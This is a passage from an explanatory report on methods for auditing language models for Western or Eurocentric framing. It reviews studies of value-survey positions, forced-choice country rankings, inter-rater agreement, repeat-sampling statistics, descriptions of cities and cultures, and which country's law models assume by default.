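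AceGPT-7B, a Saudi-Chinese model further trained on Arabic text, had no position because it refused to answer the question about national pride. For illustration only, Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This placed AceGPT at about (0.5, 1.5), nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country close by.

Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western position may reflect the instrument, ten English questions scored on two axes, more than the training text. Their evidence is consistent with this but does not establish it. A model without a position on the axes cannot show whether Arabic training moves models towards Arab countries. The two smaller Qwen models scored far higher than the rest on the secular axis, as East Asian countries tend to, so Chinese text may have had some effect. Because every prompt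 was in English, the study does not show where the models would fall if prompted in Arabic or Chinese.

The study's other contribution is a measure of noise. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. The first is calculated across ten repeats of the same prompt, the second across 30 wordings of the instruction, and the third across the average answers of the different models. A ratio above 1 means that noise exceeds the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question, or 42%. Even GPT-4o, a large commercial model, had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions.

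The "signal" in this formula is the spread between models and doesn't take countries into account. If every model gives nearly the same Western answer, the spread is small and the ratio can be high, even when that answer is clearly different from a typical Jordanian one. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to doubt that one model is more Western than another, but a weaker reason to doubt the position they share.

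### What a position on the map leaves out

None of the ten questions is about history or what makes a society civilised. A model can give answers that accept homosexuality, express trust in strangers and place little value on national pride, and still write that a people without written codes had no law. The Victorian jurist James Lorimer, who ranked peoples by civilisation, would probably have rated God, authority and national pride highly. That would put him at the traditional end of the map, far from present-day Sweden and much nearer to the Muslim countries that he thought unfit for recognition.

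The secular axis has the same limitation, because a low score for the importance of God does not show whether a model treats Islam as an obstacle to progress.

The map also comes with a theory that societies develop in stages. Inglehart and Welzel subtitled their 2005 book on modernisation and democracy *The Human Development Sequence*. An auditor who describes the self-expression end of the map as more advanced would be relying on the same kind of theory the audit is meant to detect.

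Part of a questionnaire can be a poor guide even to the rest of the same questionnaire, so a model's survey position is unlikely to show how it tells the history of law. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used a questionnaire that scores countries on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to authority. They grouped 65 countries by one or a few of the dimensions, then checked how well the grouping matched one based on all six. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance, both for human answers and for answers by models speaking for those countries.

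There is more direct evidence that questionnaire answers don't predict a model's ordinary writing well. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a project called STONIC, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with the same models' free-text responses to situations. The median correlation was 0.04, which is practically zero. Tao and colleagues had themselves warned against assuming that survey answers predict what a model does in everyday conversations.

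### Forced choices

An auditor can use a forced-choice prompt, such as "Which was more advanced in 1500, Portugal or the Kingdom of Kongo? Answer with one name." A program can score the replies, which made it practical for one audit to use 20 million queries. The format can also reveal a weak association that would be hard to detect in a balanced paragraph. However, the auditor has already assumed that the two societies can be ranked, and the model can only choose the order.

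Khan and colleagues showed that offering a neutral option can change the result. Earlier researchers had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare all pairs of 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it again produced a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

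GPT-4o may still have a leaning. Developers train chatbots to treat people equally, and a model may have learned to pick the neutral option while weaker associations still affect what it writes elsewhere. But a user who allowed a neutral answer would have seen no ranking. An auditor who reports a forced ranking of civilisations should therefore also run the same comparisons with a neutral option and report how often the model chooses it.

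The position of the options can also influence which one a model chooses. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the same slot up to 91.67% of the time, whichever option was in it. The usual remedy is to present every pair in both orders. With a fixed budget, it is better to spend queries on reversing the order than on repeating it.

*GYROval*'s results could partly reflect the order of its answer options. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and counted how often a model chose the secular or emancipative one. A word-based check identified that option in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them. The main run never reversed the order, so a model that tends to choose the second option would look more secular or emancipative. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and plan a run in both orders,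 but they kept no details of the pilot that had seemed to rule out the problem.

The models' choices also depended on the role they were assigned. Across the panel, models chose the counted option 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. A test that asks a model to judge past societies might likewise give a different result from one that asks it to draft a museum label.

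*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) compared models' answers to questions about values and opinions under several degrees of constraint. The answers changed when the prompt didn't force models to choose, when it forced them in a different way, and when the setting was open-ended and closer to ordinary use.

### Open answers and the people who score them

Open-ended answers are the best way to measure most of the five features of Eurocentric framing, because only they show what the model brings up unprompted and whose voice it writes in. But they are slow to score, and the result depends on the scoring rule.

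A sound procedure starts with a written rule and examples of borderline cases. Readers then mark each feature separately, since an answer may use a European example without ranking anyone. At least two readers should score the same answers independently, and no reader should know which model wrote an answer.

The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of answers on which they give the same verdict. This flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

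κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reader gave verdicts at random but kept the same overall rate of "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two readers score the same 100 answers. Both find Eurocentric framing in 45 and both find none in 35. Each also finds it in 10 answers where the other does not, so they agree on 80%. Since each reader says "yes" to 55 answers, they would agree by chance on 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 50.5%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60, which a common convention places at the border between moderate and substantial agreement.

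The same 80% can mean much less when the framing is rare. If both readers find it in 5 of 100 answers, neither finds it in 75, and each finds it alone in 10, chance agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa falls to 0.22. These readers agree mostly on answers where neither finds the framing, and they agree on only 5 of the 25 answers where at least one does. An audit should report kappa for each feature, because a single overall figure can hide low agreement on "repeats a colonial judgement" behind high agreement on "uses a European example".

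High agreement between readers shows that they apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule captures Eurocentrism. Two graduates of the same history course, for example, might agree that "civilising mission" is a neutral term. Nguyen and Ahmad draw the same distinction for surveys, between reliability (consistency) and validity (whether the survey measures what it is meant to measure). Readers who know the history of the society being described are more likely to notice what an answer leaves out, and their disagreements with other readers are worth publishing.

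Using a model to score the answers can cost less than using people, but the model may have the same Eurocentric defaults that the audit is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues took this risk in their human rights comparison. If an auditor uses a model, people should also score a sample of the same answers, and the audit should report kappa for agreement between the model and the people.

Open elicitation can also improve on the value survey. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) measures how well a model reproduces the distribution of opinions in a population, rather than treating the model as a single respondent. It aims to get more natural answers and to make the model less likely to tell the questioner what they want to hear. In the study's human data, the value scores of most pairs of countries correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that matches one country will therefore match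 many others fairly well, and a slightly closer match to one of them means little.

### Wording, language and settings

Small changes in how a question is asked can shift a model's answers as much as a real difference between countries. Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to five models and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the answer scale or by asking for a number instead of the words of the option. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

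The tone of the instruction has a similar effect. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed it from neutral to friendly or combative, Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 map units, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative wordings.

Rewording a question can also hide a model's refusals and make its answers noisier. AceGPT sometimes refused the question "How important is God", so Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead. This became the noisiest question in the set, with a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95 and the refusals returned. Refusals need a separate count, because treating them as neutral answers would make a model look more consistent than it is.

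An audit of Eurocentrism needs several wordings of each prompt, and they must all mean the same thing. "Advanced", "developed" and "civilised" are not synonyms. If a model ranks societies when asked which was more advanced but declines when asked which was more civilised, that difference is a finding, and averaging the results would hide it.

Translation makes measurement harder. The Chinese word for "civilised", *wenming*, also appears in public campaigns about queueing and litter, so a Chinese prompt may suggest good manners where the English one suggests a stage of history. Bilingual readers should check each prompt's meaning before anyone compares the results.

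Auditors also need to separate the language of a prompt from the country it mentions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) did this by asking models to answer as people from 20 countries, with every country's questions put in all 20 languages. The models' answers matched the United States best. If the researchers had used only Japanese for Japan and only Arabic for Egypt, they could not have told whether a poor match came from how the model represents the country or how well it handles the language.

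Evidence on the size of language effects is mixed. Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the same scenarios in English and Russian. The average change was about 3 percentage points on one axis and 4 on the other, and the largest was 7. In the team's earlier work with a different questionnaire, changing the language often made more difference than changing the model. A small language effect on one test therefore does not justify auditing only in English.

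The settings that control how a model picks words also matter. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature determines how often it departs from the most likely one. At temperature 0 it nearly always picks the most likely word, so repeated answers are almost identical. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared this method with ordinary random sampling on 143 World Values Survey questions.

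The results for one of the four models, from the French company Mistral, depended heavily on how its answers were generated. When it explained its reasoning and its answers were sampled, its average squared difference from American respondents was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When it used only the likeliest words, the difference was 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. An auditor could therefore have called the same model typically American or unlike any country in the comparison. Libovický recommends taking dozens of samples per question.

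Didenko and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change when they moved 11 models from temperature 0 to the developers' recommended settings. Their models chose between two options, whereas Libovický's gave scores on longer scales, sometimes after a written explanation. Temperature may matter more when answers are less constrained, which is a reason to test open answers at the temperature users get. If a prompt draws a Eurocentric answer in 60% of ordinary conversations, a test at temperature 0 may show that answer every time.

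### Repeats and a worked audit

Auditors put each prompt to a model several times because its answers vary. Answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence, since they share whatever is peculiar to that prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to account for this when calculating the standard error, which measures how far a result is likely to move if the auditor draws a new sample. In one reading test with several questions on each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

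In an invented example, an auditor writes 40 prompts about law, religion and invention, translates them, and puts each to a model five times in English and five times in Swahili. That gives 200 answers per language. Readers find Eurocentric framing in 60% of the English answers and 45% of the Swahili ones, a gap of 15 percentage points.

If all 400 answers were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

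√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so it would run from about 5 to 25 points. The auditor would report that the model is more Eurocentric in English.

Now suppose that repeats of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect gives the factor by which this increases the variance, the square of the standard error:

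design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1) = 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 3

In this formula, ρ is the correlation and k is the number of repeats. The 200 answers in each language carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3 to about 8.6 points, and the interval runs from −2 to 32 points. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference between the languages.

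| Assumption about the 40 prompts | 95% interval for the 15-point gap |
|---|---|
| Repeats are independent | 5 to 25 |
| Repeats correlate at 0.5 | −2 to 32 |
| Repeats correlate at 0.985 | −7 to 37 |
| Repeats correlate at 0.5, and prompt averages correlate at 0.5 between languages | 3 to 27 |

The figure of 0.985 is the median that Didenko and colleagues found for repeats at temperature 0, where asking the same question again adds almost no information. They collected between 6,338 and 11,200 answers from each model, but for most models these were equivalent to fewer than 300 independent answers. When they compared English and Russian, 11 of 22 differences were significant after correction for multiple tests if every answer was treated as independent, but none was if each scenario was treated as one observation.

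The last row of the table compares each prompt with its translation. A prompt that tends to produce Eurocentric framing in English probably does so in Swahili too, and pairing removes that shared influence. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two sets of answers come from the same questions. In the invented audit, it makes the gap distinguishable from zero again, provided that the prompt averages correlate at 0.5.

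The auditor can avoid guessing at either correlation by averaging the five answers to each prompt in each language, subtracting one language's average from the other's, and calculating the standard error of the 40 differences. The Python library *evalci* (2026) packages calculations of this kind. Forty prompts are slightly few, since statisticians often want about 50 groups before they trust a confidence interval calculated this way.

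Adding prompts would help more than repeating the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 and no pairing, the interval would stay at roughly 0 to 30 however many times the same 40 prompts were asked. Asking 100 prompts twice each takes the same 200 answers per language as the original design and narrows the interval to about 3 to 27. The extra prompts also cover more societies and periods, whereas repeating a question about medieval kingdoms a hundred times would not show how the model describes Polynesian navigation.

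## Testing answers about progress and development

Questions about progress are often comparisons, such as which country is safer, smarter or more innovative. The largest audit of how a model answers them is *The silicon gaze* (2026), by the geographers Kerche, Zook and Graham. Between March and May 2025, they put 20.3 million forced choices to GPT-4o-mini, then one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

### Ranking countries two at a time

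A typical query was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" A separate instruction limited the reply to one name. The 311 comparisons ranged from political stability to bread and body odour. The places compared were countries, states in the US and Brazil, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

The researchers turned the choices into rankings in three steps.

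1. They asked about every pair of places twice and reversed the names the second time, because in early tests the model sometimes always chose the country that came first. With 197 countries and territories, this took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries per comparison.
2. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, and lost a point if the model chose its rival both times. If the two answers disagreed, neither country scored.
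3. They added up the points. A country that won every pairing would score 196, and one that lost every pairing would score −196.

A ranking like this puts countries in order whether or not they differ on any single quality. The model's choices were not transitive, since it could choose A over B and B over C but fail to choose A over C. Repeating a query gave the same answer 97% of the time, so the individual choices were stable, but they did not fit on one scale from worst to best. The article does not report how often the choices were intransitive. A country's exact position therefore means little, especially in the middle of the ranking.

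When the question was which country is "smarter", every high-income country ranked in the top group, along with China, India and several other emerging economies. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries to rank above the middle, and Chad came last. Within Brazil, São Paulo and the Federal District ranked far above Amazonas and Maranhão, which are poorer and have larger Black, mixed and Indigenous populations.

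The pattern was similar for "more innovative", a question about countries today rather than about who invented what. *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026), the press release for the audit, lists the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as usually ranking highest. This is a preference for rich countries, including parts of East Asia that nineteenth-century lawyers would not have ranked alongside Europe.

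The audit also covered governance, but the article gives no separate ranking of how well countries are governed. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for insulting questions about individuals, such as who is uglier, lazier or more stupid, and least common for questions about safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training on human ratings taught the model to avoid insulting people but left it free to rank societies. If so, the safeguards are weakest for the kind of judgement that the standard of civilisation required. Alternatively, the model may have had clearer information about corruption and stability, since published indices of both exist.

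### Five explanations for the rankings

The researchers sort what they found into five types of bias.

| Type | How it works | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Places with more text online, especially in English, do better | France ranks first for "artsy" people, while China is in the middle |
| Pattern | The model repeats word pairings that are common in its training text | Rich countries rank as "smarter" |
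| Averaging | Many different sources shrink to one familiar image | Iran ranks first for poetry |
| Trope | Stereotypes that look harmless get past the model's filters | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", ranks first for "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for a quality that is hard to measure | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit" |

Proxy bias most closely resembles the old markers of civilisation. Lewis Henry Morgan treated iron and the alphabet as countable signs of how far a society had advanced, and Kerche and colleagues think the model treats venture capital, Michelin stars and UNESCO sites in much the same way. They did not test this or compare any of their rankings with outside figures, and they describe their discussion as interpretive.

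The five types also overlap so much that almost any ranking would fit one of them. Availability bias explains why countries with little English-language coverage rank low, and averaging bias explains why some of them, such as Iran for poetry, rank high. The typology is therefore more useful as a checklist than as an explanation. The researchers suggest that users apply it this way by asking which places are missing from an answer, what measurable proxy it uses for the quality in question, and whether the text reads like a cliché.

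Forced-choice questions hide what a model would say if it could answer freely. Khan and colleagues found that a ranking of countries vanished once GPT-4o could answer "No preference", an option that *The silicon gaze* did not offer. *The silicon gaze* acknowledges that its format suppresses nuance and any effect of OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias, and that it tested only English. It also reports that ChatGPT, when asked on its website for the best country in the world, declined to name one and listed leading countries under several criteria. All of those countries were rich and most were Western. One transcript is weak evidence, but in this case the ranking softened while the choice of examples stayed the same.

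GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. The researchers compared it with the larger GPT-4o on only one question, about which places are friendlier to LGBTQ+ people, and the models' choices differed by 3%. This comparison does not show how models released since then would answer.

### Changing only the country's name

A ranking of countries by safety might just reflect crime figures. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tried to rule this out by putting all the evidence needed in the prompt. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each task, with a gap for the name, and asked models to label them. One sentence describes a government whose funding claims did not hold up when its partners tried to check them. The correct label is "not credible" whether the gap contains Sweden or Algeria.

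For each sentence and country, they calculated

δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the model's rating of the sentence. It is the average of the possible labels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and more favourable labels have higher values. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s across all the countries that can fill the gap. A country's score is the average of δ over all sentences and tasks, so a score of zero means that its name has the same effect as the average name.

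Western countries averaged +0.277 and the Global South −0.053, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Switzerland and Finland scored highest, and North Korea, Gaza and Syria scored lowest. This result looks more European than most, since an American default would probably have put the United States at the top, although the audit itself compares the West with the Global South.

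The four tasks for countries were general sentiment, resilience in humanitarian crises, diplomatic credibility and breaches of international law. Gerrit Gong's requirements for a civilised state also included following international law and keeping up diplomatic relations. The models slightly favoured Western states on these two old requirements, even when the sentence described how the state had behaved. Israel was an exception on international law, where it scored well below average (−0.427), although it scored above average on the other three tasks (+0.149).

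The pattern ran in the same direction in Chinese and Russian as in English, but it was weaker. Scores differed from zero by an average of 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian, compared with 0.203 in English. China and Russia scored worse in their own languages than in English. Larger models showed somewhat stronger effects than smaller ones.

This design separates prejudice from knowledge better than a forced ranking does, provided that each sentence leaves no doubt about its label. When a sentence is ambiguous, using knowledge about the country can be reasonable, and Elbouanani and colleagues accept that their scores may partly reflect such knowledge. Their artificial sentences gave results that closely matched those from real text, but the real text was about politicians, parties, companies and news outlets, not countries. All sixteen models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download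 them, and they only attached labels, so the results don't show how a chatbot would write about Algeria.

### Open answers about development

McKenna and Tshuma did not restrict what their four chatbots could write. The 16 answers about development are part of a set of 112 that they collected between September 2025 and February 2026. Besides the question about the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds, they asked how African countries can achieve development, what developing countries need, and how aid organisations should work in Africa.

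All four chatbots gave roughly the same list of what developing countries need: good governance, infrastructure, education and health, a more varied economy, technology and protection against climate change. Their criticism of colonialism was mild and brief. ChatGPT called the word "underdeveloped" problematic but used it for the rest of the answer. When discussing aid, the chatbots recommended local ownership and even "decolonisation", now a standard term among aid organisations. None of the answers discussed whether aid as now organised can produce development at all. Dambisa Moyo argues in her book that it cannot, but the one answer that cited her, from Claude, mentioned her only to note that people disagree about aid.

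The chatbots also left out Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, who tried to base development on cooperative villages under the name *ujamaa*, or familyhood. They left out Claude Ake, a Nigerian political scientist who criticised the spending cuts and market reforms that international lenders demanded from African governments in the 1980s. And they did not discuss the ideas in Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term plan.

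Some of these omissions are more serious than others. Most economists judge *ujamaa* a failure, which is a reason to leave it out of a list of recommendations, but not out of a survey of ideas. Omitting Ake is harder to excuse, because the reforms imposed by lenders bear directly on what developing countries need. Omitting Agenda 2063 is the hardest to excuse, because in it African governments answer almost the same question that the chatbots were asked. McKenna and Tshuma point out that models can write about African thinkers on request. The gap is therefore in what the chatbots offer by default, and a user who did not already know the names would have no reason to ask for them.

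The other 96 answers were stories about people with South African names, and they depict progress on a small scale. Characters with Black African names tended to live in or near townships, with little money and a family that had made sacrifices for them. Schalk, an Afrikaner, had a bursary, a university place and a month-by-month plan. McKenna and Tshuma read the white characters as already belonging to institutions that the Black characters hope to reach. Each chatbot wrote only one story per name and opening line, so some of the difference between any two stories is due to chance, but the pattern recurred across the set.

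McKenna and Tshuma call their study small-scale and exploratory, and its findings "analytically suggestive rather than definitive". They do not claim that the answers are representative, and they report no measure of how closely they agreed when reading the answers. Sixteen answers are enough to show that four widely used chatbots can discuss African development without African theory, but too few to show how often this happens or whether one chatbot is worse than another.

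### What models say about cities

Studies of simpler tasks have used larger samples. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, by Rida Qadri and colleagues at Google, examined 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities written by the company's PaLM model. Three raters marked the themes of each description, such as culture, economy or history.

Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions covered culture most were in the West, while nine of the ten whose descriptions covered it least were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities whose descriptions covered the economy most, including growth and poverty, were in Africa or Asia. The researchers connect this to Western media's old habit of presenting the North as the home of civilisation and the South as a place with economic potential.

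Africa stood out most, with raters finding culture in 21.4% of the descriptions of its cities. One of the five prompts asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture, so a model that followed the instruction would have reached 20% on that prompt alone. Unless PaLM often ignored that instruction, it seems to have written almost nothing about African culture in response to the other four prompts.

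The team also asked PaLM 2, a later model, for travel advice, with prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" For each region, the table gives the share of 280 answers that mentioned at least one city there.

| Region | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% |
| Western Europe | 41.1% |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% |
| North America | 21.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 7.9% |
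| Southern Africa | 4.3% |
| Western, Eastern and Central Africa | 0% |

This is one of the few results that show a European default rather than an American one, and the default covers only part of Europe. London was the only Northern European city the model suggested, and Paris made up 94% of its suggestions for Western Europe. The model suggested European cities for art, museums and architecture, but suggested cities in Southern Asia mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey.

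Rome and Paris are popular with tourists, so some of this is ordinary good advice. But none of the 280 answers, which covered seven interests, contained a city in West Africa, a region that includes Benin City and Timbuktu. The main weakness of both experiments is their age. The raters worked in December 2022, and Google has since replaced both models. All were recruited in India, and the researchers warn that the raters may have lacked the background to judge descriptions of so many places.

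### Tradition for some, modernity for others

Stage theories of history treated distant peoples as living examples of Europe's past. A single word in a model's answer can have a similar effect. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and two smaller models, Llama 2 and Mistral, to complete sentences about a neighbour from each of 110 countries and regions. A prompt might say the neighbour was Algerian and ask what they would eat for dinner. Each model gave 100 completions per country on each of eight topics, including food, music and clothing.

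The models often used the word "traditional" for Asian, African and Eastern European neighbours, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". Nearly all of GPT-4's completions about clothing for African and most Asian countries contained either that word or the name of the culture. The models also explained foreign terms in brackets, for example by adding that harira is a lentil soup, which an Algerian reader would not need to be told. Li and colleagues conclude that the models contrast these cultures with an unstated "modern" default, which they associate with North America.

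The count is looser than that conclusion, because it included "Algerian cuisine" even without "traditional", and naming a cuisine places nobody in the past. The rates also don't divide simply between the West and the rest. Latin American countries had some of the lowest rates, alongside English-speaking and Nordic ones, while Eastern European and Baltic countries had high rates. If a model treats Latvians as more exotic than Mexicans, it still has a default, but that default is not Europe. The models are also from 2023, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

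Wan and colleagues later found a related split in interview scripts, where the reporter usually sounded like a local in the United States and like a foreigner elsewhere. "Inclusion" and "individualism" were among the words that most distinguished the American scripts. For China, such words included "piety" and "lantern", and for Papua New Guinea, "tribes" and "ceremonial". The American list also had "jazz" and "California", so every country's list contained some clichés, but only the American one contained abstract ideas that a reader would associate with modern politics.

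The same team tried to fix the problem. They first suspected that the models lacked information about other countries, so they added passages from Wikipedia and Reddit to ChatGPT's prompts, but this didn't help. Next they gave models written rules for fair interviewing and had them criticise and rewrite their own drafts. The most elaborate version, which they report only for GPT-4o, cut the gap between the United States and the other nine countries by about 78%.

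By the study's measure, the model became much fairer, but only because the reporter became an outsider in most scripts. The share of American scripts with an outsider's viewpoint rose from 0% to 80%, and the average for the other nine countries rose from 61% to 93%. This was to be expected, as the rewriting step listed "insider positioning" and assumed background knowledge among the faults to remove. Someone in Lusaka who wanted an interview that assumed familiarity with Zambian life would have been much worse off, because the share of Zambian scripts with an insider's viewpoint fell from about 41% to 2%.

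Viewpoint is difficult to score. *Not What, But How* (2026), a later audit of chatbot replies, also classifies answers as insider or outsider. Its criteria include the use of words such as "we" and "us", nuance, and whether the reply avoids reinforcing a Western narrative. These criteria can give different results. A reply could say "we" throughout and still treat Europe as the endpoint of historical progress, while a careful foreign historian would fail the pronoun criterion.

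### Where the neutral view is located

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent experiment with photographs and newer models, reported in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*. They showed 3,000 street scenes from around the world to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model described every scene eight times, once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions, for a total of 72,000 descriptions.

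To compare them, the researchers converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured

d = 1 − cos(neutral, regional)

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. A small d means that taking on the regional viewpoint hardly changed the description. The average was 0.134 for Europe and Northern America and 0.174 for the other six regions, so the Western version was about 23% closer to the neutral one. It was the closest in all three models. When the team used 20 smaller regions instead, Northern America and Western Europe came out nearest, which makes this a Western default with no clear lean to either side of the Atlantic.

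The models also rated each street from 0 to 100 on qualities such as safety, beauty and wealth. Writing as someone from Europe or Northern America moved the scores least, by 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the model. Writing as someone from sub-Saharan Africa moved them most, by 0.35 to 0.51. Wealth scores changed most with the viewpoint, followed by safety scores. People commonly use both qualities to judge whether a place is developed.

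Tone also varied with the location of the street. With the neutral prompt, nine of the ten regions with the least positive descriptions were in the Global South, though the Pacific islands and Middle Africa were both among the ten most positive. Part of the gap came from what the photographs showed. After the researchers adjusted for the type of scene, the score for Western Africa rose from 0.798 to 0.848.

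All of these distances are between descriptions written by the same model. The "African" description is the model's version of how an African would see the street, and if that version is exaggerated, the neutral description will look more Western than it is. Zhao and colleagues had real human descriptions only for Britain and Ireland, and the models' descriptions matched them poorly. Asking for a British viewpoint reduced the distance from the human text by at most 0.016, to about 0.52. The models' text was also far more cheerful, with an average tone between 0.82 and 0.98, against 0.39 for the human text. The neutral descriptions are therefore closer to the models' version of a Westerner's view than to their version of anyone else's, but they do not sound much like an actual person in Britain. All the prompts were in English, which may have added to the effect.

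### Asking about civilisation itself

No published study seems to have asked models what makes a society civilised and then scored the answers. Existing tests cover the related ideas of smartness, development, credibility and tradition, but a model could do well on all of them and still produce the claim that civilisation began with written law.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) examined how the political neutrality of 11 models shifts with the language of the prompt, using 16 languages and 14 topics. It then checked whether the languages fell into the blocs that Samuel Huntington called civilisations. Huntington's blocs scored 0.02 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match between two groupings and about 0 is no better than chance. Across 330 reasonable ways of doing the analysis, the median was 0.03 and the highest value was 0.26. The models' answers did form clusters, but these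 cut across his civilisations. This is evidence against using Huntington's blocs to organise an audit, but it doesn't show what the word "civilisation" means in the models' answers.

*LLMpedia* includes forms of the word "civilisation" in its word lists. It counts "civilizing" as language favourable to Dutch colonisers, but in articles on Babylon it counts "civilization" as a sign of orientalism, along with "exotic" and "despotic". Yet calling Babylon a civilisation is also the normal way to recognise a non-European society's achievements.

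A direct test would need few resources. An auditor could ask a model to define civilisation, using several wordings and languages, and have readers record which criteria each answer names. These might include written law, a particular religion and machinery, but also irrigation, trade or care for the old. The auditor should then ask for examples, because a model may well have learned to define civilisation broadly and tolerantly but still illustrate it with Greece, Rome and the Industrial Revolution.

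## Testing answers about law

Legal questions are a good test of a model's defaults because the answer usually depends on the country. If a user asks about unemployment benefit without saying where they live, an auditor can record whether the model requests the location, compares several countries, explains the general idea or applies one country's rules without saying so. The scoring is fairly objective, since an answer that mentions the Internal Revenue Service is plainly about American tax. But the test covers only one of the five features of Eurocentric framing, the example a model supplies when the question names no place.

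### Whose law the answer uses

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) ran this test on seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese developers. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that named a country, statute or agency. They gave each model every prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese, under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer.

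This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator read them all without knowing which model had written each one, and recorded whose law each answer mainly used. The table leaves out the "helpful" condition, which gave results broadly similar to those with no instruction.

| Instruction | Developers | Prompt language | US law | China's law | Another single jurisdiction | Several or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
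| None | American | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 69.6% |
| None | American | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 74.4% |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 36.7% |
| One answer only | American | English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 8.3% |
| One answer only | American | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 40.4% |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
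| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 47.2% |

When told to give one answer, the seven models together used American law in 74.5% of their English answers and Chinese law in 53.3% of their Chinese ones. With no instruction, the American share was only about 24%, while the Chinese share was nearly the same, at about 51%. The 74.5% shows which country's law the models favour in English when they must choose, but the 24% is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

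The language of the prompt affected which country's law the models used far more than the developer's nationality did. When instructed to give one answer, the models from Chinese developers used American law in 81.1% of their English answers and Chinese law in 0.6%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models treat European law as the default. The "another single jurisdiction" column includes Britain and the European Union, but also India and everywhere else. Across all seven models, it accounts for about 16% of the English answers under the one-answer instruction and about 1% with no instruction. Even if all those answers had used European law, the American default would have been several times as common. American law's largely English origins do not make its rules on unemployment insurance European. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants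 had to correct AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians.

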